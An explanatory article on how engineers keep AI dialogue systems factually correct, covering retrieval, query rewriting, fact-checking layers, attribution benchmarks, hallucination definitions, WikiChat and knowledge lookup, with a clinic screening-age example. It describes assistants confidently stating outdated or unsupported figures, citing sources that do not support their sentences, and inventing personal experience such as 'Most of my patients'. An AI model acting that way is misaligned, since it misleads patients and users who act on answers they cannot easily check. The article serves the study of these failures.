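# Keeping AI dialogue factually correct: source grounding, fact-checking layers and knowledge editing

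## How a dialogue system draws on knowledge

A dialogue system is software that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. People ask these systems about symptoms, contracts and benefit claims, and the answers are fluent whether or not they are right. Engineers have four main ways to make the systems more reliable: they can have the system look up documents and answer from those, check each statement in an answer against a text, let the system decline to answer when it is unsure, or correct a wrong fact inside the model.

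In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the system receives or looks up documents on which it should base its answers. In an early large version of the task, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a person played the system's role. Crowdworkers chatted in pairs about one of 1,365 topics, such as commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One partner, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, could see Wikipedia text that the apprentice could not. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program fetched the opening paragraphs of the articles that best matched the last two turns, along with the start of the article on the original topic, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard selected one sentence, or an option for using none, and then wrote a reply. The instructions told wizards not to simply copy the text.

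For nearly every wizard turn, the 22,311 resulting conversations record which sentence the reply drew on. Dinan and colleagues then trained models to play the wizard. The models had most trouble choosing the sentence. The best ones picked the same sentence as the human about a quarter of the time, though a different one might sometimes have worked as well. When the researchers gave one model the human's choice, the overlap between its words and the human reply roughly doubled, from 16.9 to 35.5 on a scale of 100. Human partners also rated how much they liked the conversation, which is reasonable for casual chat, but neither the ratings nor the overlap measures whether the replies were true.

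### A question about screening

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant on its website, and a 47-year-old patient with no symptoms asks when to start bowel-cancer screening. In the United States the usual reference is the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel whose grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover without a copay. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) recommends offering screening from age 45. It replaced a 2016 statement that set the starting age at 50. The advice covers adults at average risk, which excludes anyone who has had bowel cancer, certain polyps or inflammatory bowel disease, and anyone with a personal or family history of genetic disorders that carry a high lifetime risk of bowel cancer, such as Lynch syndrome.

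The clinic's current leaflet gives the new figure, 45, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, still yield the old one, 50. The patient's age falls between the two, so under the new figure a test is due now rather than in three years. This example assumes a model that hasn't picked up the change. A recently trained one very likely has, but the same problem can arise with any advice that changes after training ends.

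The clinic is a sensitive setting because the user cannot easily check the answer, acts on it, and may be harmed if it is wrong. A programmer can run bad code from an assistant and see it fail, but a patient who is told "50" gets no such signal, since 50 was the official figure for years and acting on it means doing nothing. The assistant's tone doesn't help either. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes language models as poorly calibrated, meaning that a model's apparent confidence is a bad indicator of whether it is correct. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that search results and citations can be outdated or wrong, and tells users to open the cited source, check its date and go to an authoritative source when accuracy matters. This is sound advice, but it leaves the checking to a person who may have come to the assistant to avoid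 it.

The expected harm to any single patient from a three-year delay is small. USPSTF reports 20.0 new cases per 100,000 people in their forties, compared with 47.8 per 100,000 in their fifties. It rates the net benefit of screening as moderate at ages 45 to 49 and substantial at ages 50 to 75. But an assistant can repeat the same wrong answer to every patient aged 45 to 49 who asks.

### From the question to the prompt

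Patients rarely type a complete question. For example, a patient who has been asking what a colonoscopy involves might then write, "And when should I start?" A search engine can't find the answer from that message alone, so the system first uses the conversation history to rewrite it as a query that makes sense by itself, such as "When should I start bowel-cancer screening?"

A retriever, which is a search program over a chosen collection of documents, takes the rewritten query and returns the passages that match it best. Some retrievers compare words, giving more weight to rare ones. Others turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and compare those. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) sets out the two steps compactly:

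$$\hat{q}_t = M(H_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad P_t = \theta(\hat{q}_t, C, K)$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's latest message, $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation before it, and $M$ is the rewriting model, which produces the query $\hat{q}_t$. The retriever $\theta$ searches the collection $C$ and returns the best $K$ passages, $P_t$.

Rewriting a user's question as a search query can change what is being asked. Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović (2026), in *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search*, give the example of a user who corrects the system with "I mean black garlic." A rewriter might turn this into a query about using black garlic in gourmet cooking, which the user never mentioned. The clinic's system would make the same mistake if it added "for adults at average risk" to a query. The phrase would make the query match the guideline better, but it would also assume that the patient has no relevant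 family history.

The obvious remedy is to add as little as possible, but the search may then miss more relevant passages. When Zerhoudi and colleagues filled in only the missing references, relevant passages ranked slightly higher than with their earlier, freer rewriter (0.231 against 0.221 on a standard ranking score), but the search found only 45% of them, compared with 58% for the freer version. Running extra phrasings alongside the minimal one raised the share to 52% with almost no loss in ranking. They report no confidence intervals, so the small difference in ranking may not mean much, though the drop in the share of passages found is harder to dismiss.

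Commercial systems do the same kind of rewriting out of the user's sight. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8, and the system sends a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". It may send narrower queries after looking at the results. ChatGPT searches automatically only when a question seems to call for current information.

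In the last step before the answer, software combines the retrieved passages, an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, called the prompt. Retrieving passages and adding them to the prompt in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### Weights and input

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's own output becomes part of its input.

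Two things determine the probabilities, and the first is the model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which Meta set by training the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. A fact is "in" the weights in the sense that, after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a very probable next word. The model doesn't store facts such as the screening age in a table, although researchers have traced such facts mostly to one type of layer in the network. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they don't reflect later changes in the world.

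The other is the input. For a single question with retrieved passages, Jurafsky and Martin write the probability of an answer as a product over its tokens. With the conversation history added, it becomes

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid P_t, H_{t-1}, q_t, x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The weights do not appear as a term because they are what computes each $p$. The passages, meanwhile, are only more text to the right of the bar. Nothing in the formula obliges the model to prefer them. When the answer reaches "Screening starts at age", the leaflet raises the probability of 45, the training raises the probability of 50, and the outcome depends on how strong each influence happens to be.

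When the text supplied to a model contradicts what it learned in training, the model quite often relies on its training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models ignored the supplied text for this reason. There does not seem to be a simple switch between the two sources. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads had appeared to steer the model towards the supplied text and others towards the stored fact, but a slight change in the degree of conflict could make them swap roles.

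The model should not always favor the document over what it learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the two do little damage on tasks that need hardly any knowledge but a lot of damage on tasks that need much of it. It also found that pushing a model to rely more on the supplied text helps in some cases and hurts in others. If the clinic had left an old leaflet in the collection and the model had learned the new figure, the model's weights would be the better source.

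Contradictions also arise within each source. A model relying on its weights alone may give inconsistent answers to "When does screening start?" and "Is 47 too young for screening?" Two documents can also conflict, even when both are current. The American Cancer Society updated its guideline in May 2026, and as Gounder (2026) reports in *The Best Screening Colon Cancer Screening Test Is the One You Actually Get*, it keeps 45 as the starting age but adds a blood test to the options. The Task Force's 2021 statement leaves blood tests out for lack of evidence. A patient who asks whether a blood test is enough could get either answer, each backed by a respectable source.

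### Where an error can enter

Outdated weights do the most damage when the system answers without searching, because the prompt then contains nothing to correct the old figure. The usual defence is retrieval, which adds the newer figure to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Knowledge editing changes the stored fact, and so the model's answer about the screening age, without retraining. An edit would also help when the leaflet is in the prompt and the model still answers 50.

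The retriever may return the wrong document or nothing useful. The clinic may never have deleted its leaflet from before 2021, and the old wording may match the query better than the new, or the collection may hold only instructions for preparing for a colonoscopy. Better search and a well-kept collection can help here, as can abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting that the answer is not known. Checking the answer against the retrieved text would not catch the old leaflet's error, because "Start at 50" is false but matches the leaflet. Someone also has to monitor the guidance itself for changes. According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), the Task Force met in November 2026 to take up recommendations for the first time since March 2025, with eight new members.

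Even with the right document in the prompt, the model can easily misread it. The first line of the Task Force's summary recommends screening for all adults aged 50 to 75, and a separate line below covers ages 45 to 49. Further down, the page mentions the 2016 starting age of 50 and another body's rule that Black adults start at 45 and everyone else at 50. Retrievers often return passages instead of whole pages, so the model may receive any one of these without the rest. If it receives only the first line and answers that screening starts at 50, the passage is true but does not support the answer. A fact-checking layer, software outside the model that examines an answer before the user sees it, is meant to catch such errors. It splits the answer into single claims and tests whether the evidence supports each one. Many such checkers are also language models, and *Task Matters* warns that a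 model acting as judge can rely on its own stored knowledge, so a checker with the old figure in its weights might reject the correct answer.

The remaining place an error can enter is the conversation itself. Suppose the assistant said at the start that screening begins at 50, and the patient now writes, "So I have three years. What should I do until then?" The rewriter takes the mistake from the history and produces a query about preparing for screening at 50. The search returns passages about people aged 50, and the model reads them together with its own earlier statement. Each step works as intended, but from a false premise. The system can guard against this by checking every answer before adding it to the history, and by searching again on the original question when a later one depends on it. Shortening the history to save space can make the problem worse. *Beyond the Final Prompt*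 (2026) points out that a condensed version may keep what the user asked for but lose whether the user accepted a suggestion, merely acknowledged it, or corrected it later. If the patient had objected that a doctor said 45, a summary could drop the objection and keep the 50.

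## True, supported and consistent: three different standards

An answer can be right in three senses. It is factually correct if it is true of the world, whatever the documents in the prompt contain. It is faithful if it is supported by the evidence, meaning the text it is checked against, even if that text is wrong. It is consistent if it agrees with the system's other answers.

Researchers often use the same words for different standards. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, call a reply "factually consistent" when it matches the supplied text and "factually correct" when it matches the world. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, use "faithfulness" for both, depending on the task. The word means agreement with the source document for summaries and knowledge-grounded dialogue, but agreement with the world for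 general dialogue and news articles written from scratch. Adding a document to a dialogue prompt therefore changes what "faithfulness" means.

For the clinic's assistant, "Screening starts at 45" is short for a statement about what the Task Force recommends, not a fact of biology. It is true of the world when it matches the advice now in force.

Truth and faithfulness can come apart in both directions:

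| | The evidence supports the answer | The evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | The prompt contains the current leaflet, and the assistant answers "45". | The prompt contains only a leaflet on preparing for a colonoscopy, which gives no starting age. A more recently trained model answers "45" from its weights. |
| **The answer is false** | The prompt contains a leaflet from before 2021, and the assistant answers "50". | The prompt contains the current leaflet, but the assistant answers "50" from its weights. |

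A checker that compares answers with the leaflet gets both mixed cases wrong for the patient, by accepting the old leaflet's 50 and rejecting the correct 45, which no leaflet supports. Rejecting the 45 is still defensible, because the clinic can't tell from the answer alone whether the model had learned the figure or produced it by luck.

Content that is true but unsupported is common, at least in summaries. Li and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the entities (names and similar details) that appeared in summaries but not in their sources were correct. They call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and they note that extrinsic additions can be useful background.

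### Consistent and wrong

Suppose the assistant answers "50", then says that 47 is too young, and then tells the patient to come back in three years. The three replies are consistent, but all of them are wrong. A contradiction between answers shows that at least one is false, but agreement doesn't show whether they are true. Alansari and Luqman (2025) report in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that self-consistency checks can find contradictions without outside evidence but struggle with subtle factual errors.

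Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how often wrong answers persist when a question is reworded. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions without supplying any documents. They reworded each question, changed the instructions and varied the settings that control how the models pick words. With ten rewordings, the models gave a correct answer at least once for 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. For 36%, they never answered correctly or expressed doubt.

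The wrong answer wasn't always the same, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that were perfectly consistent. The figure also depends heavily on the instructions. When the researchers invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell to 4%. Larger models may behave differently. Even so, an outdated screening age is a good candidate for a stable error, because Kim and colleagues list facts newer than the training data as one cause of errors that no rewording corrects.

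### Which parts of a reply need checking

Some sentences in a conversation, such as "That's a sensible thing to ask", make no claim about the world and need no evidence. A checker that required evidence for them would make the assistant tedious to talk to.

Santhanam and colleagues tried to measure how much of a conversation is like this. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and generated 3,600 replies to 100 dialogues. They varied the size of the model, the source of its knowledge sentence and the method of picking words. Crowdworkers first rated whether each reply suited the conversation and how much it needed verifying, then compared the remaining replies with the knowledge sentence.

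This gave three types of response, which the paper illustrates with a chat about tennis. The knowledge sentence lists Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and Murray as the "Big Four".

- A reply that the speaker likes Federer and Nadal, and thinks Federer is the best, is non-verifiable.
- A reply that Nadal is the speaker's favorite of the Big Four is factually consistent. It is also an opinion, but it implies that Nadal is one of the four, which the sentence confirms.
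- A reply that Djokovic has played among the world's top ten is hallucinated, because the sentence contains no such information. It may well be true.

The types overlap, since the researchers also mark the Djokovic reply as factually consistent: it adds to the sentence without contradicting it.

About 33% of the replies that suited the conversation were non-verifiable. In a second set of 1,000 replies, rated by three in-house annotators, the figure was 41.6%, though this may include some replies that the researchers dropped as unsuitable. The in-house ratings are more trustworthy because those annotators agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the in-house annotators scored 0.80 on consistency and 0.86 on hallucination, while the crowdworkers scored 0.15 and 0.21.

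The non-verifiable type includes suggestions, changes of topic, yes-or-no questions and personal information. Personal information is a problem when the speaker is software. One of the paper's examples is the reply "I live in the Arctic region." A listener would have to take a stranger's word for this, but it is false when software says it. If the clinic's assistant wrote "Most of my patients wait until 50", a scheme that exempts personal remarks would let through an invented experience that is also bad advice.

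Other researchers have automated this sorting. *TRUE* (2022) describes a dialogue fact-checking task that first detects whether a reply contains anything verifiable. If it does, the system looks for evidence and decides whether it supports the reply, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) worked with single sentences. They wanted to keep conversation attractive while holding its factual parts to a stricter standard. They labelled sentences from dialogues with four types and trained models to identify those that need no factual judgment, such as agreement and personal feelings. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and accuracy rose with more training data.

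An accuracy of 88% means roughly one mistake in eight sentences, and the figure counts an unnecessary check the same as a missed one. A missed check is worse because it can let a false claim through, while checking a harmless pleasantry only wastes a little time. Kamei and colleagues report that, with training, a model learns to call for a check when a sentence contains proper nouns or dates. This is a sensible cue for a sentence that praises a hockey player and gives his place in the 2006 draft. It would be much less useful for "You've got plenty of time", which contains no name or date but could seriously mislead a 47-year-old patient. In a clinic, it seems safer to check any sentence a patient might act on, even if some of the checks are unnecessary.

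### The "according to" test

Checking a sentence requires deciding what counts as support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Its core test is whether a typical listener would agree with the statement "According to this source, ..." followed by the system's sentence.

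The difficulty in dialogue is that sentences lean on what came before. Their example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system says "he was 25 years old". That cannot be checked until someone spells it out as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date then supports it, with a little arithmetic. Formally, let $s$ be the system's sentence, $c$ its context (the earlier conversation and the time $t$), and $E(c, s)$ the spelled-out version. The sentence meets the standard if:

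1. the system supplies passages $P$ along with $s$;
2. $s$ has a clear meaning in its context, so that $E(c, s)$ exists;
3. $E(c, s)$ is a statement that stands on its own, and not a question;
4. a typical listener would affirm "According to $P$, $E(c, s)$", taking the statement as made at time $t$.

Whether a short reply counts as supported can depend on how it is expanded into a full sentence. If the patient asks "And when should I start?" and the assistant replies "At 45", the full statement might be "Adults at average risk should start at 45", which the leaflet supports. It might also be "You should start at 45", which the leaflet supports only if this patient is at average risk, and nobody has asked about family history.

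Raters first read the reply without the source and judge whether they understand it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the reply, so a single unsupported phrase is enough to fail the reply. They do not judge whether the source is true or of good quality, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures.

People usually fail this standard in casual conversation. The team sampled 200 human replies that followed a question in Wizard of Wikipedia, and only 15.6% of the understandable ones passed. A model trained to stick to its source reached 92.4%. The human replies that failed weren't necessarily false, since the wizards were free to add opinions and things they already knew. A model that learns from their conversations will pick up the same habit, which the later dataset FaithDial tries to correct.

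*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduces BEGIN, a benchmark that applies a similar standard to about 12,000 replies from four systems, each trained on three collections of conversations. Three annotators labelled every reply. They found 23.5% fully attributable to the supplied text and 70.1% not attributable, a label that applies whether or not the content is true. The remaining 6.4% were generic, such as "I don't know about that." The generic label exists so that admitting ignorance does not count as badly as inventing something. The researchers also tried to separate contradictions from unsupported additions and off-topic remarks, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define. The systems were small and are now old, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about current assistants. BEGIN is more useful for testing automatic checkers,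 and those tried at the time tended to treat a reply as supported if it shared wording with the source.

Personal stories and opinions count as unsupported under BEGIN's instructions, but the scheme in *Rome was built in 1776* excludes most of them. The remark about liking Federer and Nadal would therefore count against a system only under BEGIN's instructions, so the two studies' rates of unsupported replies are not comparable.

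### Four hard cases

**An opinion can presuppose a fact.** The assistant says, "It's good that you still have three years before your first test." This pleasantry assumes that screening starts at 50. The treatment of Nadal and the Big Four suggests that a careful rater would look for the implied fact. The same assumption is harder to catch in a question, such as "How will you use the three years before your first test?", because AIS covers only statements. Rashkin and colleagues leave questions for future work, and suggest that one might test what a question presupposes. For the clinic, that would mean extracting the atomic claim "This patient's first test is due in three years." An atomic claim states a single fact, worded so that it can be checked on its own.

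A true statement can mislead by omission. Suppose the assistant tells the 47-year-old that the Task Force recommends screening for all adults aged 50 to 75. This is true, and the first line of the Task Force's summary supports it, but the patient will conclude that there is no need to do anything yet. Under the AIS instructions, raters fail any reply that leaves out important context, but they can catch this omission only if they see the separate line about ages 45 to 49. If the retriever returned only the first line, comparing the reply with the evidence will not reveal the gap. It helps more to compare the reply with the question and ask whether it tells a 47-year-old when to start.

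Some claims are true only for a time. "The recommended starting age is 50" was true in 2020 and is false now. AIS ties every statement to a time, so in principle a leaflet printed in 2019 cannot support a claim about the advice in force in December 2026. But a rater who sees "50" in both the leaflet and the reply will probably pass the reply unless the evidence includes the leaflet's date.

The American Cancer Society and the Task Force differ on blood tests, so whether "A blood test is an accepted way to screen" is faithful depends on whose document the retriever returned, and no agreed fact settles the matter. The assistant can avoid the problem by naming the body and the year for each position. That reply is true and stays true when the advice changes, but it leaves the patient with a choice to make.

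### Rival definitions of hallucination

"Hallucination" is the usual name for a failure to meet these standards, but people disagree about which one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word's meaning changed. Translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries it came to mean anything the document does not support, even if true, and many later papers use it for fluent falsehoods in general. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) follows this last usage, describing hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". Alansari and Luqman count content that is either inaccurate or unsupported. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports an objection to the word, that a model does not misperceive anything and is instead indifferent to truth. The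 objection may be right, but changing the word would not resolve the disagreement about which outputs to count.

Liu and colleagues try to absorb the older definitions into one. Whoever evaluates a system must first specify a reference world $W$, meaning the facts that count as true, and a conflict policy $P$, which says what wins when sources disagree. Each atomic claim $c$ in a reply $y$ to an input $x$ is then true, false or unknown, and

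$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

where $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the reply and $T$ is the function that assigns each its status. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This is a hallucination if the passage has the last word, and a correct answer if the real world does.

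Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term "hallucination" to confident errors, because a reader who sees "I'm not sure" has at least been warned. Of the 91 papers they audited, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so.

Applied to the clinic, the definitions give different counts:

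| Reply to the 47-year-old, and the evidence | Unsupported by the evidence | False under a stated policy | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Start at 45" (colonoscopy leaflet with no age) | Yes | No, if current guidance decides | No |
| "It's good that you still have three years" (current leaflet) | Yes | Yes, if the checker extracts the hidden claim | Yes, if the grader reads it as "50" |
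| "The Task Force recommends screening for all adults aged 50 to 75" (that line alone) | No | No | Yes, if the grader expects "45" |
| "The starting age is 50" (old leaflet) | No | Only if current guidance overrides the leaflet | Yes |
| "A blood test is an accepted way to screen" (cancer society's guideline) | No | Depends on which body the policy puts first | No verdict without one agreed answer |

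Stating a policy has the advantage of making the clinic decide in advance whether its leaflet or the current guideline takes precedence. The weakness is the "unknown" status. Liu and colleagues discuss a model that invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. They mark that claim as unknown, so on its own it would not count as a hallucination. Nor would a reassuring detail that an assistant made up about the clinic's past patients.

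Counting only confident errors as hallucinations has a different weakness. Kim and colleagues give one label to a question and all its rewordings, rather than labelling the reply that the user saw. If the model never gets the answer right but admits doubt under one rewording, its confident "50" to the patient doesn't count as a hallucination. This is reasonable for studying what a model knows, but a poor way to count the wrong answers that reach patients.

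For an assistant like the clinic's, the most useful meaning is a factual claim that the system states as true without support, as long as whoever reports the rate also states the test for support. This meaning covers the invented detail about past patients but not the figure of 50 from the old leaflet.

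## Answering from retrieved sources

Once the leaflet is in the prompt, the simplest way to make the model use it is to add an instruction. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests models with prompts such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Like the passages, the instruction is only text in the prompt, so the model can still fail to follow it.

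Many systems also number the passages and tell the model to put a passage's number after each sentence that relies on it, so that a patient can check the leaflet. But the model generates these numbers like any other token, and it can cite a real leaflet for a sentence that the leaflet doesn't support. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Bing Chat, an early Microsoft assistant with web search, in which the retrieved pages supported only 58.7% of the facts it gave.

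### Training on faithful replies

Developers can also train a model on conversations in which every reply sticks to its source. Most replies in Wizard of Wikipedia don't meet this standard, even though each wizard had a source sentence to work from. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) found in *FAITHDIAL* that 71.4% of the wizards' replies contained something the sentence did not support. Only 20.9% were faithful, and the rest were either empty remarks or supported but unhelpful.

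Their test of support is strict. A reply $u$ is faithful to the supplied knowledge $K$ if

$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq K,\ \Gamma \neq \emptyset :\ \Gamma \models u$$

Some part $\Gamma$ of the knowledge must entail the reply, meaning that the reply cannot be false if $\Gamma$ is true. A wizard's reply of "I absolutely love to surf" fails this test even if the person typing it really does surf.

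Ten trained crowdworkers rewrote the conversations, replacing unsupported content with content from the source sentence. The rules forbade copying, so they used their own words. If the sentence did not answer the user's question, the rewritten wizard had to admit this and offer something relevant that the sentence did contain. In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says it loves to, but the rewritten one says it is a bot and can't, sympathizes about the sharks, and explains what a surfer does. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies, as well as 28.1% of the users' messages, because those messages no longer made sense after the edits. The resulting FaithDial collection has 5,649 conversations. Three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful.

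Dziri and colleagues then trained the same small model, Google's T5, on each version of the data and had people judge 200 replies from each. The share of hallucinated replies fell from 55.8% to 23.2%. The replies also became more cooperative (3.63 against 2.97 on a four-point scale) and more engaging (2.33 against 1.72), so the model was not avoiding hallucination just by producing dull paraphrases. Some of the benefit carried over to TopicalChat, a collection of conversations that draws on news and Reddit as well as Wikipedia. The FaithDial model hallucinated in 41.0% of replies there, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself, though its replies were somewhat less cooperative.

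One variant also learned to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^+)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}$$

Here $c$ is a list of numbers that represents the conversation and its knowledge, $x^+$ represents a faithful reply, and the sum runs over that reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. The loss falls as the faithful reply comes to fit the context better than the hallucinated ones do. Training with this loss lowered the rate slightly further, to 19.9%.

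The human ratings deserve more weight than the automatic ones. A classifier trained on the edited conversations flagged only 4.3% of replies from the FaithDial-trained T5, while people rejected 23.2%. T5 is very small by current standards, so the exact rates have little bearing on today's assistants.

### WikiChat's seven steps

WikiChat, from 2023, relies on a sequence of prompts instead of special training data. In its best version, GPT-4 carries out each step that needs a language model:

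1. The model writes a search query and tags it as needing recent information, information for a given year, or neither. A search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, reorders them to suit the tag, and keeps three.
2. The model summarizes the relevant parts as bullet points and drops the rest.
3. Separately, the model answers the user from its weights, without seeing the passages.
4. It splits that answer into single claims and rewrites each one to stand alone, for instance by turning "last year" into a date.
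5. The search program fetches two passages for each claim. The model judges whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open, and keeps only the supported claims.
6. The model drafts a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. It scores the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of time, and then revises it.

If the system used the clinic's documents instead of Wikipedia, the third step would produce "50", and the fifth would discard that figure because the leaflet refutes it. The first two steps would bring the figure of 45 into the draft. The unaided answer is still useful because it can supply material that the search misses. In the GPT-4 version, it supplied 27% of the claims in the final replies.

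Semnani and colleagues tested WikiChat with 40 people, who each chatted for five turns about a recent topic of their choice with either WikiChat or plain GPT-4, without knowing which. Human raters found that Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. The paper calls this "factual accuracy", but it measures faithfulness to Wikipedia. Participants rated WikiChat 3.8 out of 5 on average and GPT-4 3.4. That difference is small given how many of GPT-4's claims were unsupported, and some participants who praised GPT-4 had not noticed plausible falsehoods in its replies.

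The topics were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, which had no search tool and had finished training before the events in question. In simulated conversations about famous subjects, WikiChat scored 98.8% and GPT-4 scored 94.9%. Major assistants can now search for themselves, so the 55-point gap reflects the systems available in 2023. WikiChat's extra steps also made it slower. It took about 27 seconds per reply, compared with 6 for GPT-4, and five participants complained about the wait. A small model trained to imitate the whole pipeline cut this to under 8 seconds, with 91.1% of its claims supported in simulated conversations. The researchers did not test WikiChat on medical or legal questions.

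### When the leaflet gives 45 and the weights give 50

Researchers can test whether a model is following the prompt or its training by supplying facts that it cannot have learned, because they are false. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) took 400 entities from YAGO, an encyclopedic database, and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might receive London's population and area. They put the altered facts in the prompt of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and asked it about them.

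The model gave the altered value 87.3% of the time. The rate was 77.8% for the most popular quarter of entities, judged by Wikipedia readership, and 89% to 93% for the other three quarters. Some wrong answers gave the real-world value, and others matched neither that value nor the one in the prompt. Crespin and colleagues suggest that the model is least likely to give the altered value where it is most confident in what it learned. This is plausible, but they did not measure its confidence. They also note that the overall rate depends on how the prompt is worded.

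The old screening age probably resembles a fact about a famous entity, because "50" must appear in much of the training text. But 45 is a believable correction, whereas London's population is an implausible figure for Paris. The model will therefore probably follow the clinic's leaflet most of the time, but not always.

### Looking up the fact itself

KARLA, a system built by Crespin and colleagues, looks up facts in a knowledge base instead of leaving the model to choose between two numbers. Each entry in the knowledge base has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Paris, population, 2,047,602". Before stating a fact, the model writes a query that marks the relation and names the subject. Software then pauses the model, finds the matching entry, and inserts the value with a short description before the model continues. In the clinic's case, the model would write "Screening starts at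 age" followed by a query, and the software would fill in 45.

To teach a model to do this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 encyclopedia-style paragraphs from YAGO entries, with the queries already in place. They then trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on these paragraphs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})$$

where $\tilde{x}_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $m_t$ is 0 for tokens that the knowledge base returned and 1 for all others. Training thus rewards the model for asking the right query and continuing the sentence well, and puts little pressure on it to memorize the values. In a tenth of the queries, the researchers replaced the value with a failure signal, so that the model would learn to fall back on its weights when the knowledge base had no entry.

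With KARLA, the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, correctly answered 78.6% of questions about obscure subjects. It answered 54.5% correctly when the same facts were in its prompt and 16.4% with no help, while the 8-billion-weight model answered only 27.3% with no help. In longer texts, KARLA did better than putting the facts in the prompt at one model size and slightly worse at the other three. It did best on altered facts, where the 4-billion-weight version gave the new value 96.1% of the time, and 95.6% of the time for the most popular entities. Changing an entry by hand updates a fact, which knowledge editing tries to do inside the model's weights.

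The method has limits that would matter to a clinic. The set of relations is fixed, and adding one requires more training. If the software matches the subject to the wrong entry, the model receives a wrong value with a clear record of where it came from. When a query has several answers, the software picks one at random. This is harmless when the text needs one of Elvis Presley's awards, but if the clinic's table held both 45 and 50, the patient could be given either. A single value also omits the condition that the patient be at average risk.

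### No useful document

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers from its weights first and has a model score the reliability of the claims. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer without a search. This saves time and money, but if "50" scored high enough, the patient would receive it without the system checking the leaflet.

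If the score is low, the system searches trusted archives on the subject, such as medical databases, and then the open web. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer, and checks that answer claim by claim. If neither search yields a supported answer, it apologizes. Haque and colleagues report that the system still claims too much when a question rests on a false premise, such as "What should I do in the three years before my first test?"

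Even a thorough search can find nothing relevant, and Semnani and colleagues observe that language models then hallucinate. When WikiChat's first five steps find nothing relevant, the system skips the draft and builds its reply around "Sorry, I'm not sure". Six participants in the user study complained that it had not answered some requests directly, but WikiChat was right not to, because Wikipedia did not contain the information.

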